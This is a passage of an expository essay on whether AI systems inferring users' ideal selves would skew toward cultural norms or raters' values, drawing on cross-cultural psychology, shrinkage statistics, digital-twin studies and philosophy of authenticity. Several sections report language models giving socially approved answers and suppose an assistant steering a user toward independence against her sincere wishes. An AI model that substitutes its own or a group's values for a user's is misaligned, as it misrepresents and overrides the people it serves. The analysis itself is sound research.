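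A deeper objection was that asking whether true selves differ across cultures may assume that every culture has the concept. Larry Hirschfeld, in *Truth and consequences*, argued that for most people the self is a series of roles within a network of relationships, and that the "authentic me" is a peculiar convention of wealthy Westerners. In the *“True self” Journal Club General Discussion* (2017), Noga Arikha added that in the West, too, the true self was for a long time the social self with its duties. She saw the lone authentic individual as largely a product of Romanticism. In *Hamlet*, Laertes's father tells him to be true to himself, and Laertes later sets out to avenge him without considering who he is apart from being a son.

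Translation makes this objection harder to answer. De Freitas and colleagues checked their Spanish and Russian materials by having them translated back into English. That can catch a wrong word, but it can't show that Russians or Colombians would speak of a true self unprompted. The questionnaire also defined the true self for participants, so they could answer sensibly even if they had never thought in such terms. The story of the assassin would be a better test because it never mentions a true self, but De Freitas and colleagues used it only in the United States.

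Other contributors accepted the concept but questioned whether people always think the true self is good. In the Romanian village where Umbres did fieldwork, people described certain individuals as immoral deep down and avoided them however well they behaved. The villagers also believed that a child born to Roma parents and adopted by Romanians would grow up inclined to steal or beg. In *The True Self, Supernatural Agents, and the Problem of Evil*, Victoria Fomina gave the example of the *exotiká*, malicious spirits in Greek folklore whose kind acts people take for tricks.

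Dan Sperber suggested in the general discussion that the experiments might create the effect, because their participants have nothing to lose by thinking well of a stranger. People choosing a business partner, by contrast, watch for hypocrites who seem good but are bad underneath.

Strohminger answered that she and her colleagues had claimed only that the belief is robust across several cultures, not that it is universal. She also cited unpublished work by De Freitas and Cikara in which people became less hostile to members of another group after thinking about those members' true selves. This suggests that even prejudiced people may think individual outsiders are good deep down. De Freitas and colleagues similarly argue that people may attribute a bad essence to a group as a whole but a good one to a particular member. But Strohminger accepted that some groups may be so hated that people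 see their members as entirely bad.

That exception would matter for an AI that learned about people from the judgments of others. Raters who shared the villagers' prejudice might assume that a Roma user's wishes are worse than they are. Their estimates would still follow prevailing opinion, but would be too negative rather than too favourable.

### The same idea of goodness?

Even if people everywhere believe the true self is good, they disagree about what is good. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes a survey of 3,902 people in 19 nations about which concerns they treat as moral, such as equality and purity. Purity, which includes chastity and spiritual cleanliness, varied most with culture, and people in less Western and less wealthy societies gave it more weight. If people in those societies read their own morals into the true self, as liberal and conservative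 Americans do, they should be more inclined than people elsewhere to see becoming chaste as an expression of someone's true self.

Communities also differ over whether a bad thought is wrong if nobody acts on it. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Morality of mentality and culture* that American Protestants judge immoral thoughts as severely as immoral actions, while American Jews do not. Americans generally condemned immoral thoughts less than members of the same religion in other countries did. Yudkowsky's Fred wanted to be free of hatred as well as murder. In a community that judges people only by their conduct, someone might be content with an ideal self who hates his neighbour but leaves him alone.

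Measures designed in one country can hide differences between cultures. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits* (2026) compares 67 countries on how important people think it is to have moral traits and to be seen to have them. The links with culture were modest, according to PsyPost's *How culture and age shape the way people view their own morality*. But the questionnaire came from the United States and lists traits about care and fairness, so it might understate how much morality matters to people whose moral ideal is mainly about loyalty or religious duty.

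Umbres asked in the symposium how observers would judge someone who keeps a duty that makes no sense to them, such as never eating pumpkins on Fridays. If they would not see the person's true self in that duty, they could miss much of what a foreigner cares about, even while thinking well of her.

So an AI could use the same learning method everywhere and favour different norms in different places. Suppose two women each endorse a weight of 5 for caring for a parent, but the local norm is 9 for the first and 3 for the second. If the pull *b* toward the local norm is 0.4, the AI's estimates will average 6.6 for the first woman and 4.2 for the second. The difference of 2.4 is *b* times the distance between the norms, and doesn't reflect any difference in what the women endorse. If most of the system's raters or training text came from one of the two places, both estimates would be pulled toward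 that place's norm.

### How much of a good thing?

Research on ideal selves across cultures has mostly measured how high people's ideals are and how far they feel from reaching them. A 1999 study by the psychologists Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman compared 161 students in Kyoto with students in Vancouver, 90 of European and 151 of Asian heritage.

Heine and Lehman first asked separate groups in Japan and Canada which traits mattered most for success in their own culture, and chose 20 from the answers. The students then rated how accurately statements such as "I am extremely attractive" described them, and how accurately matching statements described who they would ideally like to be. Heine and Lehman avoided free listing because they doubted that anyone could count synonyms and opposites by the same standard in Japanese and English.

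The Japanese students saw themselves as further from their ideals than the Canadians did, but their gaps were less closely linked to depression. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that their ideals were higher, because a more modest view of one's actual self would also widen it. Across 91 published comparisons, Westerners clearly tended to have a flattering view of themselves, and East Asians on average did not.

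The weaker link with depression is a reason for caution about using emotion to identify ideals. Higgins held that falling short of an ideal brings sadness, but a student in Kyoto may see her shortcomings as a normal part of trying to improve. The link still exists outside the West, however. *On being yourself in different cultures* (2009) reports that wider gaps between ideal and actual selves were associated with lower well-being in the United States, Russia and China.

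*How much is enough in a perfect world* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) asked how much of a good thing people would choose if they could have any amount. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100, where 100 for happiness meant never being sad. They also wrote down their ideal IQ, and how long they would want to live with and without a pill for eternal youth.

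The researchers expected lower ideals in cultures they called holistic, meaning those most influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to see good and bad experiences as connected. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and the second had 5,650 in 27.

| Average ideal | Holistic, study 1 | Other, study 1 | Holistic, study 2 | Other, study 2 |
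|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five personal goods (0 to 100) | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Lifespan in years (median) | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Lifespan with eternal youth (median) | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

Most people everywhere chose less than the maximum. The cultural difference on the five goods was consistent but small, with culture explaining 3 or 4 percent of the variation. It might partly reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the questions about IQ and lifespan didn't use a scale. This reply is stronger for lifespan than for IQ, because the difference in IQ nearly disappeared in the second study.

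The averages also do not divide neatly between East and West. In the second study, Indonesia and the Philippines had two of the highest averages for the five goods, at about 82, while Germany and Poland were at 72, close to Japan's 71. China, at 79, was above the average for the non-holistic countries. South Korea had the lowest average, at 64, and Mexico the highest, at 84. Hornsey and colleagues also found that a country's collectivism did not predict its ideals for the five goods.

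None of the goods that participants chose for themselves was a moral trait. Morality appeared only in the questions about the ideal society, and participants from holistic countries did not reliably differ from others in how much of it they wanted. Participants decided for themselves what morality involves, so a Korean and a Mexican could both choose 90 and have different societies in mind.

### When duty is part of the self

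It is fairly simple to say how much health someone wants, but harder to say whose wishes count as her own. Markus and Kitayama made the contrast between independent and interdependent selves famous in *Culture and the Self* (1991). They thought the interdependent view was typical of Japan and other Asian cultures, and also of many African and Latin American ones. According to *Selfhood and Identity in Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, and Hinduism*, proper conduct in Confucian thought means knowing how to act in relation to others, above all in five relationships, including those between father and son and between friends.

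Takamatsu, Park and Matsuo (2024), in *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries*, argue that this heritage has taken different forms:

| Country | How the self relates to others | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| China | A "lesser self" belongs to a "greater self" made up of significant others | Family first, but also friends, neighbours and colleagues |
| Japan | A private self among intimates, a restrained public self with everyone else | A narrow circle of intimates |
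| South Korea | Family-like bonds of "we-ness", together with loyalty and rank | Relatives, and others once a bond has formed |

The paper is theoretical and describes whole nations in broad terms. But the idea of a greater self explains how a duty could be somebody's own. Suppose Nadia thinks of her mother's welfare as part of her own. "I ought to look after her" and "ideally I would be a more devoted daughter" may then express the same aspiration, in which case the "ought" is not evidence that she is giving in to anyone.

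Experiments on choice suggest that other people's wishes need not feel like pressure. *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master* describes one in which European American children were more motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were more motivated when their mothers chose for them. If the Asian American children had told an AI that they wanted to do what their mothers had picked, the AI would have been wrong to treat this as conformity and look for a hidden preference.

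An AI could make this mistake while trying to avoid bias. Suppose its designers worry that Nadia's ideals might reflect her aunts' norm, so they have it discount any ideal that sounds like a duty. If Nadia endorses a weight of 8 for caring for her mother, the system might estimate 5. Among people who think grown children should put their own lives first, the norm might be 2. The estimate would then be halfway between Nadia's weight and theirs, so the correction would have replaced a possible bias toward her aunts' norm with a definite bias toward another group's.

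Even people with a relational self don't welcome every expectation. Nadia could regard her mother as part of herself but her aunts as interfering. In the Japanese pattern that Takamatsu and colleagues describe, the number of people whose wishes count in this way may be very small. Among Korean undergraduates, the gap between a person's own actual and ideal selves was more closely related to well-being than the actual-ideal gaps they saw in their family or country.

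Nationality is also a poor guide to which kind of self someone has. *Beyond the 'East-West' Dichotomy* (2016) warns that psychologists have relied too much on comparing North Americans with East Asians, and that common questionnaires on independence and interdependence often fail to show the expected differences. *Situational self-assertion in self–other dilemmas among young adults in five cultures* (2026) asked young adults how far they would assert their own wishes against those of their parents and friends. In dilemmas involving parents, self-assertion was high in the United States and Japan, and lowest in China. An assistant that assumed East Asian users wanted to defer to their parents would often misjudge Japanese users.

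## How could a learning system turn these patterns into a bias?

An assistant that predicts a Japanese user will defer to her parents is relying on a supposed norm instead of knowledge about her. A system that tried to learn people's ideals could make this kind of mistake in four ways. People might answer its questions the way others expect them to. Raters might judge someone's wishes by their own values. The system might fill gaps in its data with a group's average. If it is a language model, it might fill them with what it learned in training. These faults affect different people, and more data would fix only some of the faults.

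### People answer as others expect

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers they think others will approve of. Survey researchers reduce it by asking indirectly, as Weeber, Hinz and colleagues explain in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). For example, a researcher can describe workers who differ at random in sex, age, job and salary, and have people rate how fair each salary is, instead of asking them whether women deserve lower pay.

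An assistant that asks Nadia who she would ideally be takes no such precaution. Suppose she endorses an ideal of 4.8 out of 7 for devotion to family, but answers 0.8 points higher on average because 4.8 would sound cold. Any single answer might be 5 or 6.5, depending on her mood. Averaging hundreds of answers removes this random variation but not the constant shift, so the average will settle near 5.6 and the assistant will become confident of a figure she doesn't endorse.

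This mainly affects people who endorse less of an admired quality than others expect of them. Nadia's cousin, whose ideal is 6.9, can answer honestly without embarrassment. But if many people inflate their answers, the group's average also rises, so an AI that learned the norm from surveys would end up with a stricter one than people privately hold.

Evidence from several audiences can at least show that someone presents herself differently to each. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) analysed 79 chat logs from 18 people, each covering one relationship or group. A language model rated how strongly the person expressed each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification, such as achievement, tradition and benevolence. From these ratings alone, a classifier matched other conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. Before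 seeing any results, participants recorded how they thought their values differed between relationships, and their answers tended to agree with the system's (an odds ratio of 1.78, where 1 would mean no link).

An AI that read only Nadia's messages to her family might therefore picture her as more devoted than one that read her messages to colleagues, and another ten years of family messages would not correct that picture. Both pictures could be accurate, since different relationships bring up different topics, and Koo and colleagues do not treat any relationship as more authentic than the rest. But the AI would be wrong to assume that Nadia endorses whatever she shows to one audience.

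### Raters supply their own values

Suppose a company pays people to judge which plans would suit the person Nadia wants to be. These raters may read their own values into her ideals, as American liberals and conservatives do with a stranger's true self. If they share her aunts' views, they might put the weight she gives to caring for her mother at 6 instead of the 4 she endorses. Hiring a thousand more raters like them would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4. Raters who believed in 4 would get Nadia right by luck, but if her cousin endorses 8, they would estimate 6, which is halfway to their own view.

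In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a reason to doubt that even a year of watching Nadia would show raters what she cares about. Methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour usually assume that people are rational apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

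They divided a person into two parts. A reward function records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Among the possible explanations of everything Nadia does are these:

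| What Nadia values | How her planner works |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | It produces the same behaviour whatever she values |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | It always picks what she values most |
| Anything except what she does at each moment | It always picks what she values least |

All three are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as a scientist normally would. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. The absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex, because it must include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay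 for chocolate, and why it sways her less for wine. Any sensible account also has a mirror image, with the values and the planner both reversed, that is about equally simple.

Their example of a more ordinary ambiguity is a poker game in which the same call could serve opposite aims. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand.

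Watching Alice in other games would help a human observer only because humans already assume a great deal about people. The theorem applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Such an observer still needs an assumption about what people are likely to value or what counts as acting rationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They infer that humans must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

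An observer could adopt the normative assumption that a person's good impulse is the real one. When someone wants two incompatible things, the observer would attribute the morally better desire to the person's values and the other to the planner. This gives a definite answer where behaviour alone gives none, and the answer is often welcome. It implies that the addict wants to be sober and that Yudkowsky's Fred doesn't really want to murder Steve. Many people seem to reason this way already, as their judgments about Jim's attitudes to race suggest.

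To apply the assumption, someone has to decide which impulse is good. A rater who agrees with Nadia's aunts will see the job abroad as a temptation and her short temper on the phone as a lapse. A rater who thinks grown children should live their own lives will see the ambition as hers and the guilt as a distortion. Both can explain everything she does, because each can attribute whatever doesn't fit to weakness, so more evidence about her behaviour won't resolve their disagreement. A system that learned from their judgments could pick up the assumption even if no designer wrote it down.

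Asking Nadia does not entirely avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the system must still assume something about when people's statements express their values. But under that assumption, Nadia still determines what her values are. If the system instead assumes that "the good impulse is the real one", that decision passes to whoever defines what is good.

### The system fills gaps with the group average

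A system can also pull people toward a norm when everyone answers honestly and no rater is involved. Suppose it has asked Nadia only once about devotion to family, and she answered 4.8. She may have been in a bad mood. If the group's average is 6.2, a sensible statistician would guess that her settled ideal is somewhere in between. This is shrinkage, and the usual formula is

estimate = group mean + *w* × (person's average answer − group mean),

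where

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*).

Here *t*² is the variance between people's settled ideals, *s*² is the variance of the noise in one answer, and *n* is the number of answers (in the earlier formula for bias, *n* was the norm). The weight *w* runs from 0, when the system has no answers from the person, to nearly 1, when it has a great many.

Let *t*² be 0.5 and *s*² be 1. With one answer, *w* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and the estimate is 6.2 − 1.4/3 = 5.73. With ten answers that average 4.8, *w* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and the estimate is 5.03. The last column below shows what happens if Nadia endorses 4.8 but always answers 0.8 points higher.

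| Number of answers | Weight *w* | Estimate if her answers average 4.8 | Estimate if they average 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.73 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 5.70 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 4.83 | 5.61 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4.80 | 5.60 |

More answers reduce the shrinkage in both columns toward zero, but they never remove the 0.8. If the group mean is also the prevailing norm, shrinkage alone produces a pull *b* of 1 − *w*, which is two thirds after one answer and one sixth after ten.

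Designers accept this pull because it makes the system more accurate overall. The next table compares the average squared errors of a raw estimate, which uses the person's answers without adjustment, and a shrunken estimate.

| Person | Endorsed ideal | Raw, one answer | Shrunken, one answer | Raw, ten answers | Shrunken, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone exactly at the mean | 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
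| Nadia's cousin | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Nadia | 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

After one answer, shrinkage cuts the cousin's error by two thirds but barely reduces Nadia's. After ten answers, Nadia would be better off without it. Shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone whose ideal differs from the mean by more than √(2*t*² + *s*²/*n*). If ideals follow a bell curve, that is about 5 percent of people after one answer and 14 percent after ten. A company that judged its system by average error would see an improvement in both cases.

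The pull is also stronger where people mostly agree. If *t*² were 0.2 instead of 0.5, Nadia's ten answers would give an estimate of 5.27 instead of 5.03. In Tappin and McKay's ratings, people agreed slightly more on how desirable moral traits were than on how desirable other traits were. If people's ideals follow the same pattern, a system would be slower to recognise an unusual moral ideal than an equally unusual ambition.

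The estimate depends heavily on whose average the system uses. If it grouped Nadia with engineers whose ideals average 4.8, one answer of 4.8 from her would give an estimate of 4.8. If it grouped her with her aunts, whose average is 6.9, the same answer would give 6.2, assuming people within each group differ from one another as much as before.

In practice, a system will rarely have ten of her answers about devotion. It is more likely to have hundreds of her answers about other things and to predict her ideal from people who resemble her in those respects, as Khambatta and colleagues' recommender did with articles. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that this may reveal little. It divides each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average, much as an ideal can be divided into shared and distinctive components.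 In one dataset, 2,057 Americans answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

About 61 percent of the variance in people's departures persisted from one occasion to the next, so most of what set them apart was not noise. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

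The researchers tested how much of this they could predict from a person's other answers. They trained an ordinary statistical model on other participants' answers to each question. Using a person's earlier records on other topics, the model explained 15 percent of the variance in their departures, about a quarter of the part that persisted. The questions covered matters such as policy and economic choices, not ideal selves, but if ideals behave similarly, the *n* in the formula should count mainly answers about devotion itself. A system could have detailed data on Nadia's politics, spending habits and personality and still have to estimate from the average how much family matters to her.

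### A language model fills gaps from its training

A language model with little information about a user still has to start from some assumption about them, even though it doesn't calculate a group mean. The values that models themselves express give some idea of what that assumption might be. *Value Portrait* (2025) compares 44 models and reports that most prioritize benevolence, security and self-direction. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had models choose between two qualities at a time from a list of 32 that they might have. The models put moral qualities first, then a clear understanding of themselves, and self-esteem last. A model that filled in a user's ideal self from its own would therefore emphasize moral qualities.

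Models also tend to give answers that people approve of, as Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 using personality questionnaires. Weeber and colleagues tested whether the indirect questions that make people more candid have the same effect on models. They gave four sets of short descriptions to eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and to roughly 500 people per set. Respondents rated how close they could feel to a stranger, how likely they were to hire an applicant, how fair a worker's pay was, or how likely they would be, as a landlord, to invite someone to a viewing.

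On the question about strangers, people rated Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries lower than others, whereas some models rated Syrians significantly higher than Poles or Ukrainians. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to favour marginalised groups, although negative biases still appeared in tests where the group was less prominent. Asking indirectly therefore did not remove the models' tendency to give socially approved answers. Because the models were not imitating anyone in particular, the experiment shows their default answers but not how much those answers would change given information about the user.

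In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from a real election survey as 5,441 imaginary Americans. They told the models each person's age, race, gender, political outlook and other traits, which matched the proportions in the survey. For nine of the questions, the researchers labelled one end of the range of answers as more socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance. They then measured how much further the models leaned that way than the real respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

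| Model | Average lean toward the desirable answer | Average size of the gap in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A lean of 0.2 means that the model chose the approved option roughly 20 percentage points more often than people did, or moved about a fifth of the way along the scale. The larger Llama model was inconsistent. For instance, it supported gay marriage less often than the real respondents did. Telling the models that nobody would judge their answers, as survey researchers tell people, did not reliably help, and it widened GPT-4.1-mini's average gap by 0.07.

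On all nine questions the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the lean may be partly political. For a conservative user, it might be a lean away from conventional morality as her own community understands it. All these models are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

### Digital twins and user profiles

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person, using detailed information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared the people's answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes.

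The twins' answers correlated with their counterparts' at only 0.20 on average. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the people they imitated. Peng and colleagues describe the twins as overly "shrunk" toward the base model, which replaces the group mean in the shrinkage formula.

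Some of the differences between the twins and their human counterparts had a moral direction. The twins were more inclined to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were worse at capturing differences between people on questions where social desirability was prominent, and Peng and colleagues found some evidence that they gave more socially desirable answers to those questions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. They were also more accurate for people whose political views or religious attendance were moderate than for people at either extreme.

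Ahn and colleagues reanalysed Peng's data together with three other datasets. In all four, guessing the average human answer for everyone was 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 more accurate than using the model's individual predictions. The models explained 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the variance in people's departures from the average. Training a model further on people's answers made its predictions vary more in one dataset, but it became worse at capturing each person's particular pattern in both datasets that allowed a comparison. A system can therefore represent users as realistically varied while attributing the wrong ideals to many of them.

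More recent work is more encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer had talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and each had also filled in surveys. The simulations then predicted their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

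| Source of the answers | Match with the person's survey answers | Agreement with a model told nothing | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 75% | 61% |
| Model given interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 64% | 73% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – | 80% |

(The last two columns come from a subset of 200 participants.)

Always giving the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. Demographics barely improved on that, while people's own accounts improved on it a good deal. With only demographics, the model's answers were closer to its generic answers than to the person's. Interviews and surveys reversed this. They also raised the spread of the model's answers from 70 to 87 percent of the human spread and practically eliminated a slight liberal lean.

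The difference from Ahn's results may come from the newer model, the interviews or the questions. Ahn and colleagues also found that models did much better on people's support for policies than on other topics, and most General Social Survey questions are about attitudes. Park and colleagues' richer information did not improve predictions of how people behaved in economic games with real money. Across eight kinds of distortion, it closed about half the gap between simulated and real people but eliminated none of the distortions.

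Most assistants will have ordinary conversations to learn from, not two-hour interviews. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people from varied cultural backgrounds who had texted a chatbot for a month. A model used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values. Its predictions correlated moderately with the participants' own answers, at about 0.58. About 30 percent of the ratings matched exactly, and 64 percent came within one point on a six-point scale. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 75 percent thought the profile based on their own answers represented them better.

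The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If this holds more widely, a woman might sincerely want the life her aunts led while her assistant steers her toward independence. But with 20 participants, it is hard to tell whether the pattern comes from a cultural skew in the model or a peculiarity of the sample. The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. A Korean participant attributed some of the differences to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of a scale.

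Some errors came from treating silence about a value as indifference to it. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but it had never come up in his chats, and the model gave it a 2. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." In pilot tests by Koo and colleagues, models also gave low ratings to values nobody had discussed, until the researchers added a "no data" option. Longer conversations would provide some of the missing evidence. But a user who accepts a wrong estimate may start to answer in line with it, and the system would then treat her later answers as confirmation.

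All these studies concern people's current opinions, values or choices. No published study appears to have tested directly whether a language model can infer someone's ideal self, or whether its errors lean toward the norm. *AI Twin* (2026) is related, using AI clones to show language learners a more fluent "better me", but it presents an ideal to users instead of inferring one from evidence. Khambatta and colleagues did infer ideals, though only for news articles. A direct test would need people's own considered ideals, a model's estimates of them from other evidence, and a separate measure of what their community expects. Researchers could then check whether the errors for people like Nadia lean toward her aunts' expectations, toward the model's own defaults, or in no consistent direction.

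## Is a pull toward convention an error, or what the person endorses?

Even a direct test would need a way to tell which ideals are a person's own. If Nadia's answers match her aunts' expectations, she may have made those expectations her own, or she may never have questioned them. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a fictional boy whose terrible ideals were conventional for his time and place.

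### Huck Finn's better self

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience torments him. Everyone he knows regards helping a slave escape as theft, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never done Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles off, Jim calls Huck his only friend. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

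Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in, and that only a feeling he can't defend holds him back. If an assistant had asked Huck who he would ideally be, he would probably have described a boy with the backbone to hand Jim over. The usual argument for learning from ideals is that behaviour also includes lapses, but Huck saw protecting Jim as a lapse, so an AI that served his ideal self would have helped the slave hunters.

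Modern readers tend to see Huck's sympathy for Jim as expressing his true self. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* reports that several philosophers do too. The good-true-self effect would lead us to expect this from people who abhor slavery. Huck's neighbours might have said that the real Huck was an honest boy and that Jim had led him astray.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, notes that in the novel Huck finds Jim very like himself, with the same language and superstitions, and is surprised when he apologises to Jim. On her reading, Huck is "a good boy with imperfect knowledge" who has come to see Jim as a person without realising it, and this is why he can't betray him. She attributes to Bennett the view that Huck is merely soft-hearted and does the right thing by accident.

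These readings imply different behaviour from Huck at other times. A squeamish boy might be unable to hand Jim over but still be willing to cheat him, whereas a boy who saw Jim as an equal would treat him better in many small ways. A person's behaviour over a long journey can therefore show that he values something he would never list among his ideals.

An AI could fail Huck by accepting his stated ideal, which reflects the morality of slave-owning Missouri. It could also misunderstand him by assuming that, deep down, he shares its designers' hatred of slavery. That assumption would help Jim, but Nadia's aunts would be reasoning in the same way if they decided that, deep down, she wants to stay at home.

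Rudy-Hiller imagines a Huck who has the same sympathies but overcomes them and turns Jim in. Rudy-Hiller argues that this Huck would be to blame, even though the betrayal would not express his real self. What Huck values is a separate question from what he should do. An AI could refuse to help catch Jim because it would harm Jim, without any theory about Huck's real self.

### Wanting a desire to win

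The best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, such as to take a drug or visit their mother, and second-order desires about which desires to have. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire move one to act. A therapist has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if she wants to feel a craving for heroin, to understand her patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make her take any.

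Frankfurt compared three addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. Another is glad of his craving and wants to act on it. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers have adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The account is also a natural way to understand endorsement. On this view, Nadia endorses being more devoted if she wants to act on her concern for her mother.

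Endorsement need not involve any wish to change. Frankfurt (2005) later wrote that people may want to be different or to remain the sort of person they find themselves to be. Nadia, for example, could endorse the ambition she already has.

Behaviour that fits a person's ideal may have another cause. Scanlon observes that for Frankfurt even the willing addict lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. If Nadia stays because she can't face her aunts, and happens to approve of staying, an observer might wrongly conclude that she stayed because of her ideal.

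On Frankfurt's account, Huck's sympathy has the same status as the unwilling addict's craving, because Huck wants his conscience to win. After lying to the slave hunters, he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever comes handiest, which makes him more like Frankfurt's wanton. But it isn't obvious why the higher-order desire should have the authority here. *It's Easy Being Free* suggests that when someone's desires conflict with her second-order volitions, the rational course may be to revise the volitions, which would have been good advice for Huck.

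The higher-order desire may also come from other people. The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a Deferential Wife who wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She forms few values of her own and counts them as less important than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund observes that the wife seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference. On Frankfurt's account she may therefore be autonomous, although she prefers to serve partly because her society expects it of women. A third level of desire wouldn't solve this problem, since she could have absorbed that from her society too.

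Rudy-Hiller adapts a distinction from Allan Gibbard that may help. Someone accepts a norm if it moves her because of something she cares about, and is in the grip of a norm if it moves her only through habit, upbringing or peer pressure. For example, a person in the grip of kosher rules she has kept since childhood may realise that they mean nothing to her. On the theory Rudy-Hiller discusses, caring about something involves wanting it for itself, being committed to go on wanting it, judging it favourably, and having feelings that rise and fall with how it fares. If Nadia cares about her mother, good news about her mother's health will lift her mood even when nobody is there to see it.

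This gives an observer more evidence than a statement of approval does. But the observer still can't separate Nadia's values from her community's, because upbringing can teach people to care about things as well as to follow rules. The Deferential Wife, for example, may care deeply about pleasing her husband.

### Preferences that fit a narrow life

People's wants can also shrink to fit what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster attributed these adaptive preferences to an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts his account with those of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who emphasise lifelong habituation.

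Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with. She might well describe an ideal marriage as one without violence, even though her behaviour suggested that she accepted her own marriage. Learning from her ideals would then correct the error in her case. It would not do so for the fox, because he has lost his desire for the grapes and would leave them out of his ideal life.

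Social pressure can also add to someone's ideals. The philosopher Paul Benson imagines a successful, well-liked student who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. An AI that tried to help her become her ideal self might book her many beauty treatments.

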